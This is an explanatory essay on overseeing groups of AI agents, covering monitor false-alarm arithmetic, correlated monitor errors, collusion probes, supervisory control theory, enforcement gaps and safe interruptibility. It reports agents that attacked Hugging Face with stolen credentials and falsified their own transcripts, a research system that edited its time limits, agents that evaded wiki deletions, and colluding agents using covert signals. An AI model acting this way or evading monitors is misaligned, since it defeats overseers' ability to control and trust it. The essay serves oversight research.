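With α = 0.9, for example, an agent's score rises from 0.1 to 0.19 after an event with the maximum risk of 1. The guard then checks more facts about that agent's later actions. The last component, the referee, uses a small model for the first ruling and sends any decision to block to a larger one. If the larger model confirms the decision, the guard blocks the action and sends the agent the reason.

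QuadSentinel decides without a person, but an overseer may want someone to judge the unclear cases. The two facts are a starting point for that reviewer but don't settle the case, because the key may have expired or may be a dummy example from a manual. The reviewer has to find out what the key opens, whether anyone approved the publication, and whose agent made the request. If each case takes five minutes, one reviewer can decide 96 in an eight-hour day.

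The guard can detect only breaches of prewritten rules. It also treats as false any fact it has not established, which is risky under partial control. If another firm's agent has already leaked the key through a channel the guard does not read, the guard still treats the key as secret.

### A million actions a day

Harmful actions are usually rare, which makes even a good monitor hard to use. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At five minutes each, reviewing the 10,094 alarms would take about 105 people working eight-hour days.

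A higher catch rate would hardly help, because catching every harmful action would add only five true alarms to the existing ten thousand alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless actions.

For the same reason, a balanced test can make a monitor look much better than it will be in use. On AgentHarm, a test that pairs harmful tasks with harmless versions, 97.4% of the tasks that QuadSentinel blocked were harmful. The percentages that Yang and colleagues report fit a test with 88 tasks of each kind, in which QuadSentinel blocked 75 harmful tasks and 2 harmless ones. If the same rates held for each of the million actions, QuadSentinel would raise about 85 true alarms and 22,700 false ones, so only 0.4% of its alarms would be real. Because the rate of false alarms is based on only 2 errors in 88 tasks, the true rate could plausibly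 be anywhere from about 0.3% to 8%.

The usual remedy is to add a slower, more careful check that examines only what the first one flagged. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 500 false ones remain, which six reviewers could handle in a day. But the overseer now misses 14 or 15 harmful actions instead of 5.

QuadSentinel's referee shows both effects. When Yang and colleagues removed its second, larger model, the guard blocked every harmful task but also 34.1% of the harmless ones. With the larger model, it blocked 85.2% of the harmful tasks and 2.3% of the harmless ones. Across the 88 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks, the larger model cleared 28 of 30 false alarms but wrongly let through 13 harmful tasks. Whether it is worth including depends on what those harmful tasks would have done.

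When the state tracker checked every fact at every step, the guard had more information but caught no more harmful tasks, and its false alarm rate rose from 2.3% to 7.4%. The guard also used almost as many tokens as the agents it watched and added a third to the running time, though two rival guards had higher overhead.

### When two monitors make the same mistake

An overseer can also run two monitors on the same actions. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The table applies this to the million actions, assuming each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

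| Which actions go to a reviewer | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Those one monitor flags | 90 of 100 | 9,999 |
| Those either monitor flags | 99 of 100 | about 19,900 |
| Those both monitors flag | 81 of 100 | about 100 |

These gains shrink if the monitors tend to fail on the same actions, and disappear if they always do. Suppose 5% of harmful actions are too well disguised for either monitor to recognise, and each monitor misses another 5% by chance. Each still misses 10%, but together they miss about 5.3%, roughly five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Both monitors may also flag the same unusual but harmless actions, so in practice they would agree on more than 100 false alarms.

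Bisconti and colleagues argue that this is likely when language models supervise other language models, because the supervisors can share the agents' biases and take part in the same feedback loops. They recommend different kinds of oversight signals, more than one way to observe the agents, and separate authority for different supervisors. They support their claim with argument rather than measurement, but Wijk and colleagues came across a good example.

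The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of the Hugging Face attack, in which some of the attackers had run on the same model. One attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then asked a second analysis agent, running on the same model, to review the write-up. It made the error worse by suggesting that the first agent might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

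The overseer can measure how often two monitors make the same mistakes by planting test cases whose correct answer it knows, running both monitors on them and counting the cases that both get wrong. If each misses 10 of 100 planted cases and they miss 6 of the same ones, the second monitor catches only 4 of the 10 cases that the first misses, far below the 90% it catches overall. The estimate depends on the planted cases, and harmful actions that nobody thought of may fool both monitors more often.

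### Replacing part of the judgement with a proof

A check depends less on a model's opinion if a model reports the facts and ordinary software draws the conclusion. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a trip to Paris. The user sets a budget of $800 and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March.

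FormalJudge breaks the request into small questions, such as what the bookings cost and when the flight arrives. It reads the answers from structured records where it can and uses a language model for the rest. It then writes the requirements in Dafny, a programming language that supports mathematical proof, and a program called a solver checks whether the facts satisfy them. The $750 total is within the budget, but the check-in date is one day before the arrival date, so the trip fails. A model judging the whole trip at once might overlook this error.

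Zhou and colleagues tested the method on the work of seven models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. Each figure below is the average accuracy across the seven models.

| Test | Model judges directly | Model writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe use of tools | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Users' requirements in everyday tasks | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Detecting invented results | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

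FormalJudge's advantage was largest when agents had invented results instead of admitting failure. It checks only the agents' actions and what those actions returned, not the agents' explanations, so a persuasive story has less effect on it. A judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) was over 90% accurate at detecting deception by agents ten times its size. This matters to an overseer that cannot afford to run a monitor as capable as the agents.

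The "correct" answers in these tests came from a majority vote of three AI models, one of which was also the judge. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with other models, which may make the same mistakes as the judge. The direct judge ran on the same model as FormalJudge, so this does not by itself explain FormalJudge's lead.

A proof also guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the stated facts and rules. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the steps where a language model breaks down the request or extracts the facts. Their Paris example contains such an error. The user asked for a hotel from the day of arrival, but the formal rule requires only a check-in on or after that date, so a booking from 20 March would pass. A person reading the rule could easily correct this before the agents started work. False facts are harder to deal with, particularly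 if they come from another firm's agent and the overseer has no record of its own to check them against.

### Detecting that agents act as a group

A guard that checks each action against a rule can miss coordination in which every action is allowed. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for such coordination in the pattern of actions over time. In his experiment, each agent guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others were playing. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents react in the same way, the total keeps swinging past the target, so they do better when some adjust more than others.

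His tests use mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One of them compares how well the group's current result predicts its next one with how well the individual agents' actions do:

S = I(group now; group next) − sum over agents of I(agent now; group next)

Suppose two agents each choose between two channels. Each agent's choices look like coin tosses, but the two agents alternate between matching in one round and differing in the next. An overseer who sees both current choices can predict with certainty whether the agents will match in the next round, which is 1 bit of information. Either agent's choice alone gives no information about this, so S = 1.

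Coordinated agents can still score zero or less. If two copies of a model always make the same move, and that move fully determines the group's next result, each copy's move alone provides the whole bit of information about that result, so S is 1 − 2 = −1. Riedl warns that such redundancy can hide coordination from this test, and he uses it alongside others. He also compares the real record with altered versions. For example, shifting each agent's record in time preserves that agent's own patterns of behavior but destroys its alignment with the other agents. If the score drops after the shift, those individual patterns alone cannot explain the original score.

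In the main experiments, groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents showed signs of acting as more than separate parts even with plain instructions, but their actions were poorly aligned with the goal. When Riedl gave each agent a personality, the agents began to differ from one another in stable ways. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, their contributions began to complement one another in reaching the target.

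The method is useful under partial control because it requires only a record of actions, which an overseer may have even when it cannot read another firm's messages. But it needs many rounds and a measurable group result. It also does not distinguish good coordination from bad, since the teamwork Riedl detected was what the game required. An overseer could use a high score as a reason to examine a group more closely, but not as evidence of collusion.

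Rose and colleagues looked for collusion inside the models instead. They fitted probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. A probe is a simple formula that turns an agent's activations into a suspicion score. They then combined all the agents' scores to judge whether any group was colluding. The overseer does not know in advance which agents to suspect, and ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, while twenty can form over a million.

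The best way to combine the scores depends on how many agents collude. Suppose honest agents' scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how far collusion among ten agents moves two possible alarms, in units of each alarm's standard deviation when all agents are honest.

| Collusion | Average of all scores | Highest single score |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents' scores rise by 3 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
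| All ten agents' scores rise by 1 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

The highest score works better for detection when two agents are strongly suspicious, and the average works better when all the agents are slightly suspicious. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every such case, and none of their methods came first on all tasks and models.

In the hardest task, agents playing blackjack shared information about the cards through innocent-looking public signals. Strong Claude models reading the transcripts could not tell colluding games from honest ones unless they had seen examples of that kind of signalling. With examples only from the committee discussions, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games. The best activation method for each of the four models tested had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. An AUROC of 0.99 means a randomly chosen colluding game gets a higher score than a randomly chosen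 honest one 99% of the time.

That still allows many false alarms. If the scores for honest and colluding games follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 has to flag 5% of honest games to catch 95% of colluding ones. The published range also uses the best method for each model, while an overseer has to choose a method beforehand. Rose and colleagues add that in later work by other researchers, their probes still ranked most cases correctly when colluding agents knew about the monitoring, but could catch far fewer at a fixed threshold.

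The probes worked only partly when collusion arose without instructions, which is the case an overseer would most like to detect. They also need access to the models' internals. All four models were open-weight, so anyone can download and inspect them. A firm that runs its agents on its own servers would have to supply the activations or run the probes itself, and the overseer would have to trust the results.

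### Finding the responsible agent

An overseer can know that a group has failed without knowing which agent to correct. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They tested three automated methods for identifying both. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and only 14.2% for the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were not accurate enough for practical use either.

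An overseer that used the best method to decide which agent to fine would therefore fine the wrong one almost half the time. Misidentifying the faulty step can also lead the overseer to fix the wrong thing. If one agent misreads a date and another books a lorry for it, changing the booking agent's instructions will not stop the first agent from misreading dates.

Newer tools include AgentRx, which tries to identify the critical step in a failed run. But Yan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that automated diagnosis performs too poorly to be used without developers. Their program, InconLens, helps people compare repeated runs of the same task. It marks the points in each run where the agents obtained necessary information, such as the structure of a database, so a developer can see where a failed run departed from a successful one. An overseer can compare runs of its own agents this way, but it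 usually can't make another firm's agents repeat a task.

### What summaries leave out

Few overseers read the original logs. A sub-agent reports to an orchestrator, the orchestrator to a team's manager, and the manager to the person in charge. If each of the three passes on 90% of the important findings, about 73% (0.9³) reach the person in charge. For 90% to reach that person, each would have to pass on about 96.5%.

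This assumes that each level loses findings at random. If all three levels tend to leave out the same things, more than 73% of findings may get through, but the person in charge will never hear about some kinds of problem, however many reports arrive. Longer reports from the same levels will not necessarily fix this.

An overseer can find common problems by reading a small random sample of the original records, but is likely to miss rare ones, even if they are disastrous. If the overseer reads 1% of the records, a problem that occurs in 300 of them has about a 95% chance of appearing in the sample, while one that occurs in only ten has less than a 10% chance. The five developers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed wanted to see an overview of many runs first, with a way to go from any point in it to the original messages and logs.

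### Reconstructing an incident afterwards

The Hugging Face investigation gives an idea of how much work it takes to find out what a large group of agents has done. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke to nine researchers, and analysed about 1,300 transcripts as well as the message board. OpenAI gave them free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate they used $400,000 worth, or about $300 per transcript. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 of the agents OpenAI had launched would cost about $3 million.

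The first set of evidence was far from complete. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the set. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

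OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simple search for agents that used the board. Some of these were already in the first set. With the combined set, the investigators could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent, though a few of the links were only likely. Other overseers could use the same test to estimate how much a record leaves out, by picking events at random from another record and looking for them in the first.

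The investigators discovered only on their third visit, with better evidence, that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. An earlier automated search for deception had missed this. A new search found clear evidence of it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but it also missed some cases. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests, and subtler ones might have left no evidence.

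AI agents did much of the reading, and they made mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages in total, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators ran twelve automated searches for particular kinds of behaviour but did not have time to make much use of the results from three. They believe that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but could not have covered the material in six days. They noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol misleading them on purpose, but could not rule it out.

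Some gaps remained at the end. The transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, and agents had also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to answer. It could also remove confidential information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

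Even so, they had the cooperation of the company that ran the agents. Hugging Face could record what the attackers did on its servers, but the transcripts and message board were on OpenAI's side. An overseer in Hugging Face's position would have had to work out from its own logs that hundreds of intruders were sharing their discoveries.

### The person at the end

A common answer to these difficulties is to have a human check what the agents do. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that this often gives a person responsibility without the means to exercise it. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. In their account, a person can oversee an agent effectively only if they know enough about what the system can do, see enough of its actions, have real control over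 its behaviour, and can intervene in time. A pause button only partly meets the last condition, because the user still has to know when to press it.

The company Sakana AI built a system to automate scientific research and set time limits on its experiments. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who looked only at the finished result would have had no reason to suspect this. To notice it, the reviewer would have needed to know about the limit and read the changes to the code.

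Passi and Singh also point out that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent when it is nearly always right. Monitors with many false alarms have a similar effect. A reviewer who dismissed all 10,094 alarms in the earlier example without reading them would be right 99% of the time, so measuring reviewers by how often they are right would reward them for not looking. An overseer could instead mix in planted cases and measure how many its reviewers find.

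When people keep formal responsibility but can no longer see how the system reaches its decisions, they become what Passi and Singh call "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures that others helped cause. Passi and Singh propose dividing the work of oversight between the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Builders should make it easy to connect a result with the steps that produced it, give users practical controls before the agent starts, and show information suited to the task instead of everything at once. Organisations that use agents should give reviewers time, training and the authority to act, and should build in oversight at several levels.

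They also want these organisations to require access to incident records, independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures. These requirements would help most under partial control, where the reviewer's own logs may record only the last step of a failure. Passi and Singh base their case on close observation and do not measure how many more failures their arrangements would catch. Giving a reviewer more authority would also do little to reduce the number of alarms. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of those alarms and checks 96 a day will find, on average, fewer than one that is real.

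## How an overseer intervenes

A reviewer who confirms that an alarm is real still has to stop the agent before it does harm. In the 1980s, the engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham worked out when that is possible. Their supervisory control theory describes a system that produces events on its own while a supervisor watches. The supervisor can prevent some events, called controllable events, but not others, and it cannot make any event happen.

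A building's owner has only partial control over other firms' robots. The owner can keep a gate shut, so entering an aisle is a controllable event, but a robot's movements inside the aisle are uncontrollable. If two robots enter a narrow aisle from opposite ends, they will block each other, and the owner can't prevent this once both are inside. The owner therefore has to hold the second robot at the gate, even though entering the aisle is harmless in itself.

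### The controllability condition

Let L be the set of all sequences of events that the system can produce, and K the set of sequences that the overseer accepts. If K contains a sequence, it also contains every beginning of that sequence. A supervisor that sees every event can keep the system within K if the following holds for every sequence s in K and every uncontrollable event u:

if su is in L, then su is in K.

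Here su means the sequence s followed by u. The condition is that if the system has behaved acceptably so far, no uncontrollable event that could come next makes its behaviour unacceptable.

Suppose an agent asks for a key to a storage server, and the overseer issues or refuses it. The server carries out any command that comes with a valid key, so the overseer can withhold the key but can't prevent a deletion after issuing it. There are four possible sequences: nothing happens; request; request, issue; and request, issue, delete. An overseer that wants no deletions must rule out the fourth. It must also rule out "request, issue", because an uncontrollable deletion can follow, which violates the condition. The remaining two sequences, "nothing happens" and "request", satisfy the condition, so the overseer must refuse the key.

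The overseer can apply the same reasoning to larger systems by working backwards from the harm. It marks every state from which uncontrollable events alone can lead to harm, then refuses every controllable event that leads into a marked state. If the system starts in a marked state, no overseer can guarantee safety. Otherwise, this procedure refuses only the events it must refuse to keep the system safe. The drawback is that the number of states grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five possible states each have 5¹⁰ combinations, almost ten million, so an overseer of a large group can usually analyse only the most dangerous parts.

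Issuing the key and revoking it at the first sign of misuse fails the condition, because the deletion may happen before the revocation. Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA* describes two sample alerts from Nightwatch, a monitoring service that Hugging Face launched after the July attack. In one, somebody uses an access token from two suspicious addresses to open 60 private repositories and copies 22 of them before anyone revokes the token. In the other, an account makes a private dataset public, and the first outside download follows four minutes later. A server could have refused to publish the dataset, but nobody can recall a copy after a stranger has downloaded it.

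The overseer can often change which events are controllable. If the server requires approval before each deletion, the overseer can safely issue the key and decide later. A read-only key prevents deletion altogether. Backups that agents cannot reach may make deletions harmless enough to accept, though they don't prevent them.

### When some events are hidden

An overseer that cannot see every event must make the same decision after any two histories that look the same to it. Suppose a deletion does no harm if another firm's agent has already made a backup, but the overseer cannot see whether it has. All requests for the key needed to delete data then look alike, so the overseer must refuse all of them to guarantee that no data is lost. If 95 out of 100 agents have made backups, it refuses 95 harmless requests to stop five harmful ones.

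A receipt from the backup server would solve this by letting the overseer see that the backup was made. The agent's own claim to have made one would not be enough for a guarantee, since the agent could be mistaken or lying.

An overseer that accepts some risk can instead weigh the benefit of harmless deletions against the damage from harmful ones. If a harmless deletion provides 1 unit of benefit and a harmful one does 10 units of damage, issuing all hundred keys brings a net gain of 95 − (5 × 10) = 45. If a harmful deletion does 50 units of damage, the result is a net loss of 155. In this example, issuing all the keys is worthwhile only if a harmful deletion does less than 19 times as much damage as a harmless one does good.

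### Warnings that stop nothing

An overseer's software may not prevent an event even when it could. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, separates the chance that an audit flags a harmful step (p_d) from the chance that the program running the agent then halts (p_e). Most tests combine the two. Wang calls the failure to act on a flag the enforcement gap, and found it in five common designs and software kits for agents, including AutoGen and LangChain. In each, the program recorded the audit's warning and carried out the plan anyway. Wang attributes this to developers adding self-criticism to improve agents' work rather than as a security measure.

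A better monitor helps only if some flagged steps are stopped. Suppose p_d, the chance that the monitor flags a harmful step, rises from 0.7 to 0.9. If p_e, the chance that a flagged step is stopped, is zero, the improvement has no effect because the agent carries out every flagged step. If p_e is 1, the share of harmful steps that get through falls from 30% to 10%.

To measure the gap, Wang planted a harmful step in agents' plans and restored it whenever the agents revised the plan. Both conditions used the same auditor, but in one its flags were only logged, while in the other any flag ended the run. The table shows how often the planted attack succeeded.

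| Test | Flags only logged | Any flag ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's own tasks, commercial and open-weight models | 48.3% | 10.8% |
| 200 tasks, five commercial models | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| AgentDojo, an independent benchmark, three models | 56.2% | 15.4% |

Acting on the flags reduced successful attacks by 73% to 91%, without any change to the auditor. In these tests, it mistakenly stopped no more than 2% of any commercial model's harmless tasks.

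Many of the remaining attacks succeeded because the program could not interpret the auditor's verdict. For this reason, Grok-4.3's attack success rate on the 200 tasks stayed at 31.7%, while the other four models' rates were 1% or lower. Wang trained a separate controller to interpret unclear verdicts. An overseer could also require verdicts in a fixed format and treat any unreadable verdict as a refusal, although this would interrupt more harmless work.

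The results do not match Wang's theory as well as the preprint claims. The theory's formula assumes that every attack succeeds unless someone stops it, so it predicts a success rate close to 100% when flags are only logged. The actual rate was about half that, presumably because many planted steps failed for other reasons. Still, the difference between the two conditions is large and appears in all three tests.

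Wang also uses the enforcement gap to explain Emergence World, a simulation in which the company Emergence AI let groups of agents live together without supervision. Wang says the groups collapsed into crime, starvation or enforced conformity with no outside attacker. Wang describes agents in the GPT district as paralysed by inconclusive verdicts, and those in the Claude district as so unanimous that they suppressed dissent. But Wang calls the comparison a motivating analogy, and the experiments with planted steps do not test it. A binding stop might have prevented crimes, but it would not have fed starving agents, because a supervisor can only prevent events.

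### Where to put the refusal

An overseer can block an action most reliably at an enforcement point, which is software outside the agent, such as a server or a permission system, that can refuse the action. Many agent frameworks have no such point, because a tool runs as soon as the model calls it. *OpenBot* (2026), early-stage software from the company CopilotKit, puts a gateway between the call and the tool. Every request to use the browser, a file or another service goes through the gateway, which checks it against a policy and writes a record before carrying out the action. If the gateway refuses a request, the record names the rule responsible. Each agent also has its own browser and folder, so it cannot use another agent's logins.

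With a single gateway, the overseer can change a rule for all agents in one place, but a mistake in a rule also affects them all at once. The gateway protects only the resources that agents can't reach any other way.

Enforcement points can also protect agents from one another. *The Gemma Challenge and the Case for Agent Collabs* (Patiño, Tunstall and colleagues) describes a project in which more than 100 agents and people worked for six days to make the language model Gemma 4 run five times faster. Hugging Face hosted the project on a central server with shared storage, and designed it so that one agent could not delete everyone else's work, on purpose or by accident. An instruction not to delete others' files might have prevented deliberate deletion but could have done little about accidents.

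Some rules are harder to enforce this way. A server can require two approvals before it accepts a change, but it cannot detect whether the approvers read the change. If agents need one another's approval to finish their own tasks, they have a reason to trade approvals, much as Cahyono's pairs came to accept each other's work without the required log. The server would still enforce the rule, but nobody would be checking the changes. Choosing reviewers at random makes such trades harder, and automated tests do not depend on the reviewers.

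### Comparing the interventions

Refusing an action is one of several ways an overseer can intervene. The table compares the main ones and gives a rough estimate of how fast each is.

| Intervention | What the overseer needs | Speed | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an action | An enforcement point that the action must pass | Immediate | The task that needed the action |
| Narrow permissions | Control of keys or accounts | Fast | Honest work that uses the same permission |
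| Limit the rate | A server that counts requests | Always on | Urgent work at busy times |
| Cut links | Control of the channels between agents | Fast if there are few channels | Corrections and shared knowledge |
| Isolate an agent | Control of everything it can reach | Fast | Tasks waiting for its results |
| Replace an agent | A substitute and the right to install it | Slower | The old agent's unfinished work |
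| Roll back | Earlier copies and a record of changes | Often slow | Good work done since the copy |
| Stop everything | Authority over all the agents or their computers | Fast, if prepared | All work, including repairs |

A rate limit works even when the overseer does not know which agent is at fault. It caps the harm at the permitted rate multiplied by the time until somebody notices. In the Nightwatch example, opening 60 repositories would have taken 12 hours under a limit of five an hour. The overseer also needs a limit for the whole group, because 700 agents each limited to five repositories an hour could together open 3,500 in that time.

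Cutting links between agents stops errors or harmful plans from spreading without shutting down any agent. The hard part is choosing whose links to cut. Suppose one of ten agents is faulty, and a detector identifies it 80% of the time but wrongly flags each honest agent 10% of the time. On average, the overseer then cuts off 0.8 faulty agents and 0.9 honest ones. The remaining agents can work around the missing ones if everyone talks to everyone, but in a chain, cutting off an agent in the middle stops all the work beyond it.

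The overseer may want to cut a suspect agent's links in one direction only, so that the agent can still receive messages but cannot send any. Its errors then stop spreading, and other agents can still correct it. This works only if the overseer controls every channel between the agents, and OpenAI did not have that control in the Hugging Face incident.

Isolating or replacing an agent removes its influence but not necessarily the cause of its behaviour. Cahyono's replacement agents often learned to collude when the reward for colluding remained. The overseer also loses information if it deletes the old agent, so it should save the agent's records first.

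The longer a problem lasts, the more good work a rollback is likely to discard. Suppose 50 agents each make four changes an hour to a shared program, and after six hours somebody finds that one of the first changes was faulty. Restoring the copy from before that change removes about 1,200 changes, most of which may have been good. With a record of which changes depend on which, the overseer could undo only the faulty change and those that relied on it. A rollback can't recall a payment, a sent email or a file that somebody outside the system has downloaded.

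An overseer can refuse actions, limit rates and cut links on its own servers and channels without the agents' owners cooperating. It usually needs their cooperation to replace another firm's agent or undo work stored on that firm's computers.

### The cost of delay

Activity that doubles every two hours grows eightfold in six hours. A delay in intervening can therefore make a problem more than proportionally worse, and can even determine whether the intervention works.

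Suppose agents have put 50 harmful pages on a website, the number doubles every two hours, and a moderator can delete 100 pages an hour. After four hours there are 200 pages, increasing by about 69 an hour. A moderator who starts now can delete pages faster than they appear and clear the site in about three and a half hours. After six hours there are 400 pages, increasing by about 139 an hour. If the moderator waits until then to start, the number of pages keeps rising, and faster each hour, despite the deletions. In reality, such growth eventually slows, for instance when all the available agents have joined, but that may be too late for the moderator.

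Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reports that in 2026, agents that were only supposed to read the internet turned a little-used German wiki into a message board. The wiki's moderator first noticed the posts on 2 June. Over five days later that month, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. At that pace, each day of agent activity added three days of cleanup. The agents also noticed the deletions and made backup pages. The edits stopped on 22 June, but the moderator needed another five weeks to remove the remaining pages.

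Deleting pages does not seem to have stopped the agents from posting on the wiki. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* found that activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI's employees learned of the wiki, and considers an intervention by OpenAI the likely reason. The wiki's moderator had seen the posts for weeks but could not stop the agents, while OpenAI could but had not known about the posts. An overseer in the moderator's position may achieve more by finding the agents' principal than by deleting pages faster.

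The moderator might also have blocked all edits if the site's software allowed it. People had edited the wiki only 20 times in the previous decade, so this would have disrupted little legitimate use. On a busy site, blocking all edits would have shut out many legitimate users.

Acting quickly also means acting on weaker evidence. Suppose a problem has done 10 units of harm, which will double every two hours if the problem is real, and an investigation takes six hours. Waiting then costs another 70 units if the alarm is real. Stopping the agents during the investigation costs 30 units of lost work if the alarm is false. Stopping at once is the better choice if the chance p of a real problem satisfies

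70p > 30(1 − p), which means p > 30%.

A less disruptive intervention lowers this threshold. If the overseer can hold just the suspicious action, for a loss of 3 units instead of 30, it should do so whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 4%. An overseer can therefore start with a limited, reversible measure when the evidence is weak, and use more disruptive ones only when it knows more.

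### What agents learn from interruptions

An intervention can also change how agents behave later. If an operator sometimes overrides a learning agent to prevent an accident, and the override lowers the agent's reward, the agent may learn to avoid situations in which the operator intervenes. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change the policy it eventually learns. Such an agent obeys overrides without learning to prevent them.

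El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that safe interruptibility is harder to achieve in a group, because agents also learn from one another's interruptions. In their example, Adam's self-driving car is ahead of Bob's on a narrow road. Both cars earn rewards for speed and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, accepting a small penalty to keep Adam from braking. When snow makes the road dangerous, Adam's car would still obey him, but he cannot brake safely with Bob's car so close behind.

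Bob never interrupted his own car, so a safeguard that covered only each car's own interruptions would miss the problem. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that a malicious Adam could use his brakes to teach Bob's car dangerous habits.

Their definition of safe interruptibility for groups has two parts. Agents must continue to try every action in every situation, however long they run. And the way an agent updates its estimates must not depend on θ, the probability that an agent follows an interruption when the operator calls for one:

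P(new estimates | current estimates, situation, action, θ) = P(new estimates | current estimates, situation, action)

Even when the definition is met, interruptions may change how the group ends up behaving. If the group could settle on more than one equilibrium, interruptions may push it towards one of them by making some situations more common.

The first part conflicts with obedience, because an agent that always follows interruptions may never try certain actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by letting θ, the probability that an agent follows an interruption, rise slowly towards 1, for example as 1 − c/log(t), where t is the number of steps so far. With c = 1, agents follow 86% of interruptions after a thousand steps and 93% after a million. An overseer would be unlikely to accept a stop button that still fails 7% of the time. The schedule covers the worst case, in which an operator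 tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that θ could rise faster in practice.

Whether the second part holds depends on what the agents can see. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a reward of 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. The second agent has come to prefer 0 and picks 1 in only 10% of rounds, to experiment. If the first agent also chooses 0, it earns the reward 90% of the time. If an operator then forces the second agent to play 1 in 90% of rounds, choosing 0 earns the first agent the reward only 9% of the time. An agent that sees only its own actions, which El Mhamdi and colleagues call an independent learner, will conclude that 0 is a bad choice and will at first choose wrongly when the interruptions end.

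A joint-action learner observes every agent's action and keeps a separate estimate for each combination. It learns that 0 with 0 gives a reward of 1 and that 0 with 1 gives none. Interruptions change how often these combinations occur but not their rewards. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that such learners meet their definition if they explore enough and their learning rule does not depend on interruptions. Standard Q-learning qualifies. The related method SARSA does not in its usual form, because it also learns from the agent's next action, which the operator may have imposed.

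Independent learners can also meet the definition if they receive a signal after each step showing whether the operator interrupted any agent, and discard the steps with interruptions. In the example, the first agent would learn from only a tenth of the rounds, but in those rounds choosing 0 would again be rewarded 90% of the time. The loss of data is severe in large groups. If the operator interrupts each agent independently in 5% of steps, ten agents can use 60% of their experience (0.95¹⁰), while a hundred can use only 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰).

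Discarding interrupted steps is safe only if the decision to interrupt does not depend on how the action turned out. If an overseer interrupts a robot whenever it slips on a wet floor and then removes those steps from its experience, the robot will learn that the floor never makes it slip.

These proofs cover agents that store their estimates in a table, and El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to later work. Partial control adds another obstacle, because Adam can choose when to brake and could signal each time he does, but Bob's car has to be built to discard those steps. Agents based on language models can also respond to an intervention without any training, by reading about it. The agents on the German wiki discussed the deletions in their messages and adapted within days, so removing interrupted steps from their training data would not have stopped them from adapting.

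### Stopping everything

An overseer that cannot tell which agents are at fault, or cannot limit them one at a time, may have to stop them all. It should decide beforehand what counts as a safe stop. A delivery robot that halts wherever it is may block a fire exit, and a program that halts halfway through a payment may leave two accounts inconsistent. Stopping every agent also stops any repairs that some of them were making.

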